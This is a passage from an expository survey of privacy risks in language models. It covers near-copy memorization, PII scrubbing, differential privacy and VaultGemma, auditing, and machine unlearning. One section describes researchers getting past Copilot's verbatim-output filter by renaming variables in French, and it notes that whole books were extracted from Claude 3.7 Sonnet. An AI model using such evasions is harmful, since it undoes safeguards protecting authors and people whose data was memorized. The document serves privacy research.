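Such near-copies still add to memorization. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further trained four small open models on data containing 100-token canaries and altered versions of them. They measured how easily membership inference could detect each canary, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered versions. A version with ten tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19.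 They call this mosaic memory because the model pieces a text together from overlapping fragments.

The researchers then searched for near-copies in SlimPajama, a training collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the collection and scaled up the results. The average passage had about 4,000 further versions that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Removing every version that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original would have left about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. A version at that distance has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so if the effects add up, the remaining versions are equivalent to at least 750 exact copies.

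This is strong evidence that deduplication is incomplete, but weaker evidence about private people, whose pages rarely have 1,000 copies. Many of the near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French towns, where only the name and a few facts change. Repetition then reinforces the shared wording, not the facts that differ. In an earlier experiment on more ordinary cases, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that almost 30% of the repeated passages they collected from the Pile also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

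A person is at greater risk when their details stay the same but the text around them changes. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College's account of the research, gives the example of somebody who updates tax documents with an AI assistant every month. If the provider trained on those conversations, a program searching for duplicates would treat each version as new, even though they all contained the same name and address.

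Stricter matching removes more near-copies but also more useful text, and no minimum match length catches every altered copy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 versions of a recent text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original word for word. They built these versions to escape matching, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with text from the web.

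### The same fact in different words

Near-copies matter less when they are paraphrased throughout. Shilov and colleagues had other language models paraphrase their canaries, and each paraphrase counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. Ntumba's statement that reworded text can count nearly as much as an exact copy is therefore too strong. Most of the paraphrases' effect seemed to come from words they kept from the original, although larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

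These figures measure memory of a particular wording, but an attacker usually wants a fact. A phone number stays the same when the text around it is paraphrased, and the Hubble experiments showed that models can learn personal facts from differently worded biographies. Wei and colleagues also found that memorization varies with the kind of detail, so a model may keep one fact from a page and lose another, a risk that comparing whole documents cannot detect.

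One alternative is to look for repeated details instead of repeated text. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts deduplication by removing documents that contain the same email address. This could protect someone whose address is on twenty different pages, but it discards everything else on the removed pages. It also needs an identifier that belongs to one person, and thousands of people may share a name.

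### Removing names and numbers

Developers can also remove personal details from the training text, much as a statistical agency suppresses cells in a table. A program replaces names, dates, phone numbers and similar items with placeholders such as "PERSON". Shilov and colleagues note that such programs make mistakes, that what counts as personal depends on context, and that models trained on the cleaned text remain vulnerable to attacks.

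A low error rate can still leave many people exposed. Suppose a program misses 5% of phone numbers, independently of one another. In a collection with ten million phone numbers, it leaves about 500,000. If one person's number appears on 20 pages, there is a 64% chance that at least one copy remains. On average, though, only one does. Because the risk that a model will reproduce text rises steeply with repetition, removal greatly reduces the risk to that person but does not guarantee protection.

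Facts that identify someone without naming them are harder to find. Wei and colleagues trained models on chat logs with randomly assigned usernames, then gave a model a description of one user's life and interests and asked it to choose that user's name from ten options. For chats repeated 64 times, the best result was 34% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. A program that deletes only names and numbers would leave such descriptions in place. Similarly, a statistical agency may suppress one cell in a table but leave other figures from which a reader can calculate it.

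Removing personal details from training text also makes a model less useful. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on original and cleaned text. Cleaning lowered general test scores only modestly. But on medical tasks where the answer needed personal details that the user had supplied, the model trained on cleaned text gave a usable reply only 64.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original text. In the remaining cases, it wrote placeholders instead of the names or dates.

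### Blocking copied output

A company can also leave the training data unchanged and block output that repeats it. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, got around it with simple changes to the prompt. When they gave Copilot the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, the filter blocked the rest. When they translated the variable names into French, Copilot completed the function with French names, and the filter no longer detected it.

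They then built a stricter filter for the GPT-Neo models. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the resulting last ten tokens match a sequence on its list, and if so makes the model choose another. The list came from the 800-gigabyte Pile but took up only 1.6 gigabytes, because it used a compressed format that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally blocks an unlisted one. The filter made the output much less similar to the training text, but the models still sometimes reproduced passages with a different spelling, punctuation mark or synonym every few words. In a separate test without the filter, counting such close matches as memorized raised the total by up to a factor of two.

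The choice of sequences is an even bigger weakness for privacy. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues listed only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, so the filter would not block a private page that appeared once. Listing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, which a large company could easily store. But even with the full list, a model could still give a phone number shorter than ten tokens in a new sentence. Blocking every short sequence in the training data would make ordinary writing impossible.

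These tests used models from 2022 and earlier, but safeguards on newer models can fail too. Researchers extracted whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example. Users of open-weight models can also leave such filters out.

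## Training with differential privacy

Deduplication doesn't limit how much a model learns from the copy that remains. Differential privacy, the guarantee behind the 2020 census tables, can set such a limit. Developers apply it with a training method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which lets them prove a limit on how much any one piece of text affected the finished model. Extending this guarantee from pieces of text to people is harder.

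### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training finds, for each weight, the small change that would lower the penalty on a passage. The full list of these changes, with one number per weight, is the passage's gradient. Training programs usually average the gradients of many passages, known as a batch, before each update. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to this procedure. In the version that Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out, the program repeats five steps:

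1. Draw a random batch of about *B* examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by dividing it by max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*), where ‖*g*‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to the total for each weight.
5. Divide the result by *B* and move the weights a small distance in the direction it gives.

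Clipping caps the influence of any single example. If the clipping threshold *C* is 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. Without clipping, one odd text could move the weights by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could hide its influence. Clipping probably affects unusual texts most, because the model predicts them badly and their gradients tend to be long.

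After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the total by at most *C*, just as one person changes a census count by at most 1. Noise on the scale of *C* therefore makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch.

Each update uses the data again, so ε grows as training continues. Random batches slow this growth, because an observer doesn't know which updates used a given example. An accounting program computes the total ε and δ from the number of updates, the chance that an example enters a batch, and σ. The δ term is a small allowance added to the limit that ε sets.

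The calculated privacy guarantee is valid only if the training program draws its batches the way the accounting assumes. Many programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses shuffling to compare methods, but warns that it can give weaker privacy than random sampling and that nobody should use this shortcut to report guarantees for sensitive data.

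### Why large batches help

The noise in step 4 doesn't grow with the number of examples, but the sum of the gradients does. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with about a billion parameters released in September 2025, with σ set to 0.61. Across a billion weights, noise of that size adds up to a random vector about 19,000 times as long as *C*. An average batch had about 518,000 examples, so the sum of the clipped gradients could be up to 518,000 times as long as *C*. With a batch of 500, the sum could be at most 500 times as long as *C*, much shorter than the noise. A smaller batch needs somewhat less noise for the same ε, but nowhere near a thousand times less.

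In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power when training with differential privacy. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from factors such as its size and the length of training. Two of the researchers, Sinha and McKenna (2025), explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that a private model's loss depends mainly on its size, the number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size. Developers should therefore train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy. Raising ε brings diminishing returns unless they also add data or computing power.

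### VaultGemma

Google's researchers used these laws to plan VaultGemma, and its final loss was within 1% of their prediction. *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data, the same 13 trillion tokens Google had used for Gemma 2 27B, would fill about 12.7 billion such sequences. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any one batch, and entered about four of the 100,000 batches on average. Counting these repeats, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did.

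Although δ is only about one in nine billion, there are 12.7 billion sequences, so the definition alone would permit a method that published one or so of them in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way, because with Gaussian noise the protection weakens gradually.

To test memorization, the developers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They found no exact matches and none that differed by up to 10%, which suggests a memorization rate below about three in a million for text sampled this way. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had a detectable rate. A proof supports the result for text that appears in only one sequence; without such a proof, a failed attack is usually weak evidence. The test could not detect a model that had learned a phone number from several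 pages without learning the text around it.

Training with differential privacy made the model much less capable. The table gives percentage scores on four standard tests: easy school science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible ending for a short passage (HellaSwag), questions about social situations (SIQA) and factual trivia (TriviaQA).

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no differential privacy |
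|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. The loss on trivia fits Feldman's argument, though, since the model can learn a rarely mentioned fact only from the few texts that mention it.

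At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. A year later, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the example of differential privacy in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the paper's tests, VaultGemma wrote Wikipedia articles with less reliable facts than ordinary Gemma models did.

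### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence. Removing one from the training data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(2), or about 7.4, ignoring δ. For a person who appears in ten sequences, the relevant comparison is with a model trained without all ten. Each removal multiplies the limit by 7.4, so the limit for all ten is exp(20), or about 485 million. By the same calculation, δ grows from one in nine billion to about 0.8%.

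For example, if only one training text reveals a random seven-digit phone number, an attacker using a model trained without that text has a one in ten million chance of guessing the number. Under the guarantee, including the text in training multiplies that chance by at most the factor in the second column.

| Sequences containing the number | Largest factor | Limit on the attacker's chance of success |
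|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | about 7 in 10 million |
| 2 | 55 | about 55 in 10 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 12% |
| 10 | 485 million | none |

The guarantee gives excellent protection when the number appears in only one sequence. With ten sequences, it no longer rules out the attacker recovering the number every time, though the attacker might still fail.

More careful accounting doesn't solve the problem. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the exact guarantee for groups of examples, assuming the attacker sees the model after every update. With δ fixed, the standard conversion makes ε grow exponentially with group size, but Ganesh found that it grows almost in proportion to group size, and no more slowly than that. At VaultGemma's original δ, ten sequences would therefore still have an ε of at least 20. Real attackers usually see only the finished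 model, but Ganesh expects this to make little or no difference to the guarantee for models as complex as neural networks.

Even a page that appears online once may enter the training data several times. Google drew VaultGemma's training documents from many collections and sampled documents from the better ones more often, up to seven times each. For most collections, it sampled each document fewer than three times. The privacy accounting treats each copy as a separate unit, so the third row of the table could apply to a single web page. Deduplication can limit these repeats.

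How a program divides text into sequences also matters. Google's program split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so one sequence might hold part of one person's biography or posts by five strangers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, warns that changing this packing can change the privacy guarantee. It also notes that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss their unit of privacy, and without that unit a reader can learn very little from ε.

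Sinha and McKenna explain that, as a consequence, VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact when many sequences contain relevant information. Developers want this for facts such as the capital of France, but it also applies to a private person's home address that appears on ten websites.

### Why web text rarely shows whose data it is

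Each row in a census file holds one person's answers, so a privacy guarantee for each row protects each person. To protect people equally well in web text, a developer would have to find every text that contains information about a person and treat all of those texts as one unit. Ted considers this "fundamentally impossible" for data crawled from the open web.

Knowing who wrote each page wouldn't be enough to protect individuals, because people write about one another. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her who will get custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. Removing everything Alice wrote would leave her secret in Bob's messages, and removing her whole conversation with Bob would still leave it in his conversation with Charlie. The paper also describes a real email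 in which an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague, though she may not have written anything in the email collection herself.

Searching for a person's name would find some of the texts about her, but it would miss a message in which Bob writes only "she's getting a divorce." The developer needs a firm upper limit on the number of sequences about each person, and every sequence the search misses weakens the guarantee by another factor of exp(ε).

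Some secrets belong to a group. More than 300 journalists corresponded about the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before they published. If a model trained on their emails with an ε of 2 per journalist, the limit for a fact that all 300 discussed would be exp(600), which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Differential privacy treats widely repeated information as general knowledge, but the journalists' emails were still secret. The ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself, but a developer would first have to identify every secret and every reference to it. Differential privacy is attractive partly because developers can use it without judging what text means.

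### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is an easier case, because a company that trains on its customers' messages usually knows who sent each one. It can make the user the unit of privacy, so that the guarantee covers everything a user contributed. A guarantee that covers each message separately can be much weaker for someone who sent many. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two messages in the training data, but one had 5,049. With an ε of 1 per message, that sender's combined ε would be at least 5,049.

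Chua and colleagues compared two remedies. In the first, the developer caps the number of messages from each user and adds enough noise to protect all of a user's messages together. In the second, the program samples users instead of messages, averages each user's gradients and clips that average, so that a prolific user has no more influence than anyone else.

The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on the emails and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With at most ten messages per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at an ε of 8 per sender and 35.2 at an ε of 1. Sampling users instead of messages gave similar results, with a perplexity of about 30 at an ε of 8 and 34 at an ε of 1.

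Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on news articles and on posts from a programming forum. Sampling users generally worked better than capping each user's examples when each user's texts were varied. In the later *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) report that both methods beat the same model without fine-tuning. A company with sensitive data may therefore gain something from private fine-tuning even under the stricter standard of protecting whole users. For the capping method, they recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per user, since a higher cap requires more noise and a lower one discards more data.

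Ramesh and colleagues tested whether a model learns facts from private fine-tuning. They trained GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its pretraining data, with each 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. They then had it generate articles and used another model to check each claim against the original. For articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The figure was 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at an ε of 8 the model had apparently learned no new facts about these products. For science articles, whose subjects were probably covered in GPT-J's pretraining data, accuracy fell less, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

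Five graduate students who checked a sample of the claims also found more errors after private training. Noise shifts probability from the correct next token to wrong ones, so the model states false facts instead of leaving out what it didn't learn. In further experiments, a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. These effects are expected when training prevents memorization, but they are a serious drawback in medicine, where both privacy and accuracy matter.

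In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to protect their fine-tuning data from extraction.

### Why "public" pretraining data still needs protection

Most private fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else trained on web text without differential privacy. Researchers call this text public and leave it out of the privacy guarantee. Starting from such a model greatly improves results. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite an example from image recognition, using a standard test with 1,000 categories. The best model trained only with differential privacy was right 39% of the time, at an ε of 8. A model first trained on four billion web images without differential privacy reached 87% at an ε of 1.

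One objection to fine-tuning a pretrained model with differential privacy is that the guarantee leaves out people whose information is in the pretraining data. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that its guarantee covers only the messages. The company is invented, but Peter W. is a real person whose number GPT-2 had memorized, and he had included that number in technical documents he sent to the government years earlier.

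Training data can include text that its writers never chose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a chatroom log of several thousand messages on sensitive political subjects, and the participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on information already online can cause further harm, because a model can spread it far beyond the place where somebody posted it. They compare this to doxing, in which a person gathers scattered details about a victim and publishes them together. The argument is convincing for facts that are hard to find, but much less so for a company's advertised phone number. In either case, the leave-one-out comparison measures what the model reveals because it trained on a page, regardless of who could already read that page.

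Developers could pretrain only on text whose writers agreed to that use, or on carefully edited sources such as Wikipedia. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew whether such data could be as useful as an unfiltered web crawl. VaultGemma's developers instead applied differential privacy during pretraining, but the guarantee covers only individual sequences.

### Guesses from general patterns

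Even a perfect guarantee for each person would allow some inferences about people. Suppose someone pastes a stranger's anonymous posts into a chatbot and asks where the writer lives. The model may recognize local slang or the name of a tram stop and guess the city. It learned those associations from thousands of other writers and would make the same guess if it had never trained on the stranger's posts. The guess may still expose the stranger, but like the guess about Jane Doe in Lincoln County, it doesn't disclose their data.

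Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, separate the two by subtraction:

advantage = attacker's success rate − success rate without the release

Differential privacy limits only how much an attacker gains from a person's data being in the training set. If an attacker can guess someone's city 80% of the time without that person's data, no choice of ε will lower that figure. A model that is good at such guesses could make many people easier to identify and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

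The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into a finished chatbot or the documents a company lets it search, and it doesn't hide the training data from the developer. These risks need other safeguards, such as limits on who can see the data.

### How far to rely on a loose guarantee

A bound describes the worst case, and attacks usually succeed much less often than it allows. Researchers measure the difference with audits. They plant canaries in the training data, run a membership inference attack and compare how often it flags the planted canaries with how often it flags canaries they left out. Under differential privacy, the first rate can be at most exp(ε) times the second, plus δ. If δ is negligible, an attack that flags 20% of the planted canaries and 1% of the others would show that the true ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.

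*UniAud* (2025) cites audits of training with a stated ε of 4. Audits without access to the model's internals could demonstrate an ε of only about 1.3, and audits with access about 2.2. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an audit using specially designed canaries demonstrated an ε of only about 0.4 when the stated value was 8. That experiment used image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

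Kulynych and colleagues make the most careful case for accepting a higher ε. They argue that the usual formula is too pessimistic, and they cite experiments in which practical reconstruction attacks failed even when ε was above 10. By that formula, an attacker could infer a yes-or-no fact with more than 99% accuracy at an ε of 10, which makes the guarantee look worthless. For the state-level data from the 2020 census, with an ε of 10.6, the usual analysis allows an attacker an advantage of more than 99 percentage points. Their analysis uses more information about the noise and lowers that limit to 52 points.

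With this method, a developer can add about 20% less noise for the same risk. In one text classification task, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. The improved limit is still high, since an advantage of 52 points could mean that an attacker's success rate rises from 24% to 76%. But the limit applies to an attacker who knows every other record in the data, and few real attackers know nearly that much.

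Given these results, it is reasonable to expect private training with an ε of around 10 to prevent most memorization of text that appears once. They don't justify substituting attacks for the guarantee, because an audit can show only that ε is at least some value. A low result may mean that the model is safe or that the attack was poor. The Census Bureau's test of its 2020 method had the same limitation.

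The tighter formula doesn't solve the problem of the unit either. Kulynych and colleagues assume that one record contains everything about the person it should protect. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems that search documents, points out that interpreting a reported ε requires knowing the unit of privacy and the most units that any one person contributed. The developers of VaultGemma, a web-trained model, could state the unit, but nobody knows the largest number of its 12.7 billion training sequences that mention the same private person.

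## Removing a person's data after training

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, and developers trained most current models without it. Someone who finds their address in a finished model can only ask the developer to remove it. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer such a request, which they can extend to 90. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that experts still disagree about how Article 17 applies to trained models. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a model's weights contain no such row. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data.

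### Exact removal

Let *D* be the training data, *F* the texts to remove and *D* − *F* everything else. *T* is the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*T*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*T*(*D* − *F*) ∈ *S*].

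If *F* contains every text about a person, the right side describes a model trained without those texts, as in the leave-one-out comparison. Someone who sees only the new model then can't tell that an earlier version was trained on *F*. The definition gives no guarantee against someone who also kept the earlier version.

Retraining from scratch without *F* meets this definition automatically, but few developers could afford to repeat a training run on trillions of tokens for each request. Even if they collected requests and retrained occasionally, they would still have to find every text about each person, which is as hard here as it was for differential privacy.

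Another exact method reduces the computation needed by training the model in separable parts. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) lists it as SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the 20 models' predictions. Each model is trained on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model before each slice. To remove a text, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that text's slice and retrains from there without the text. The other 19 models were not trained on the text, so removing it takes at most a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

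This method avoids much less retraining when a person appears on many pages. Twenty pages scattered at random over 20 shards would affect about 13 shards. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which probably reduces accuracy most on rarely mentioned facts. The developer has to choose this method before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that it can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

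### How approximate methods work

Approximate unlearning aims only for a model close to one retrained without the person's data. A few methods come with a proof that the two models are close, but nearly all of those are for models that sort inputs into categories. For language models, researchers usually train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely.

The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and raises the penalty −log *p* on the texts in *F*. This penalty has no upper limit, so the program can keep raising it until the model can no longer write sensibly about anything. Most methods therefore minimize a sum of two terms:

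L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

The first term makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. The second term, weighted by α, preserves the model's other behavior. It may be the ordinary training loss on texts the developer wants to keep, or a penalty for changing the original model's output probabilities on those texts.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a forgetting term that weakens as it succeeds. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) writes it out. For one text, let *r* be the probability the model gives it now, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The term is

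(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β),

where the developer chooses β. The strength of the push to lower the text's log probability is 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). Suppose the original model completes someone's seven-digit phone number with a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5:

| Current probability of the number | *r* | Forgetting term | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.77 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 18% |
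| 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 2% |

Gradient ascent would push at 100% strength in every row. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

If the digits are random, a model that had never trained on the number would give it a probability of about one in ten million. The formula doesn't include this target. The term keeps shrinking as the probability approaches zero, so the final probability depends on when the developer stops. Stopping too early leaves the number too likely, while stopping too late makes it less likely than other random numbers. An attacker who compared many candidates might then notice its unusually low probability.

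### Tests of removal

The goal is to match a model retrained without the data, so a fair test needs one for comparison. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues made this practical by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They check that the resulting model still answers other questions and compare it with one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tested was effective at unlearning. Later methods scored much better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of 1 for closeness to the retrained model when removing 1% of the authors.

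*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test for unlearning in language models. But TOFU is an easy case, because the researchers know exactly which 20 question-answer pairs mention each author, and no other text mentions that author.

*MUSE* (2024) uses two datasets of real text, one of BBC news articles and one of the *Harry Potter* novels. It measures whether the model can continue the removed text word for word and whether it can answer questions about that text. GPT-4 wrote the questions and was instructed to avoid any that common knowledge alone could answer. A third score uses membership inference to compare the model with a retrained one, and a fourth measures knowledge the model should have kept.

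### Knowledge that returns after compression

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used MUSE to test whether approximate methods delete knowledge or only hide it. Quantization is a routine form of compression that stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The researchers used several methods to make models unlearn the novels, then compressed each model to four bits per weight. The table gives scores out of 100. Verbatim scores should fall to the retrained model's level, while retained-knowledge scores should stay high.

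| Model | Verbatim score | Verbatim score after compression | Retained knowledge before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained texts | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, plus penalty for changed probabilities | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| Negative preference optimization, plus training on retained texts | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
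| Negative preference optimization, plus penalty for changed probabilities | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

Across the experiments, models trained to forget using methods with a retention term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after compression. The compression program had no access to the novels, so most of the text must still have been in the weights before compression.

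Compressing a model to four bits can undo unlearning because rounding erases small weight changes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so four-bit compression rounds every weight to a multiple of 25. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. Eight-bit compression rounds to multiples of about 1.6, which preserves the change, and in the experiments it left the unlearning mostly intact. Unlearning methods use retention terms and small update steps to protect the model's other abilities, but these also keep the weight changes small and therefore easy to erase. Gradient ascent without a retention term survived compression, but only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

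The researchers' own remedy made larger updates during training but changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. Verbatim recall scores stayed low after compression, though in one configuration the model's score on factual trivia fell from 6.7 to zero.

Methods from 2026 withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting mostly survived both four-bit and eight-bit compression, with some loss of general ability at four bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the verbatim score for the *Harry Potter* novels was 0.87 after four-bit compression, practically unchanged. On the news articles, compression raised the verbatim score from 1.1 to 5.8 and the question-answering score from 19.4 to 28.8. The latter is still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a retrained and compressed model, although the two set-ups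 may differ. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly without bringing the forgotten text back, so that rounding does little harm. It improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% over the remedy from Zhang and colleagues.

These results show that the 2024 failure was avoidable, but they are much weaker evidence that the knowledge was deleted, because compression is only one way to bring it back. Bogen and colleagues cite a case in which further training on harmless, unrelated text restored information about biological hazards that a model had unlearned. As with extraction attacks, passing a known test is little evidence that a model will pass the next one, whereas retraining gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the test.

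### Exposure by comparing two versions

Even perfect removal can expose the person who asked for it. Someone with the models from before and after a deletion can look for the difference, just as two salary averages revealed the pay of the employee who left. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, worked this out for linear regression, which predicts a number such as income from a weighted sum of a person's attributes. If β⁺ lists the weights fitted with a person's record and β⁻ the weights after full retraining without it, then

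*C* × (β⁺ − β⁻) = *a* × *x*,

where *x* is the deleted person's list of attributes and *a* is a single unknown number. *C* is a grid of numbers describing how the attributes vary together in the training data, and an attacker can estimate it from a public sample of similar people. To find *a*, the attacker uses the fact that such models normally include a constant attribute that equals 1 for everyone. If the calculation gives 0.2 for the constant, 9 for age and 8 for weekly working hours, then *a* is 0.2, and the person was 45 and worked 40 hours a week.

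Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. Membership inference against a single model of the same kind did little better than guessing, so the deletion itself created most of the risk.

Language models are too complex for this equation, but a similar attack works on them. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. To recover a removed text, the attacker supplies its first half and chooses each next token by the score

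log *p*_new + *w* × (log *p*_old − log *p*_new),

with *w* greater than 1, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Suppose the old model gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 and a more common word 0.40, while the new model gives them 0.05 and 0.50. The old model alone would choose the common word. With *w* = 2, the score is the logarithm of *p*_old²/*p*_new. That ratio is 1.8 for the correct token and 0.32 for the common word, so the attacker chooses correctly.

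The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole second half of a removed text exactly, using texts from MUSE.

| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |

For the Llama model, most of the attacker's success comes from the old version alone, and comparing it with the new version adds only about five percentage points. For Phi-1.5, which had memorized less, the comparison more than doubles the attacker's success. The fine-tuning datasets were small and the attacker already had half of each text, so a single page in a large web crawl would probably be much harder to recover.

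Deleting one person's data can also reduce the privacy of the people whose data remains. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that a user who requests a deletion can better work out whose records remain, because they can query the model before and after it. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) used predictions from before and after deletion to distinguish deleted, remaining and unseen records, and tested this on five unlearning methods and six datasets.

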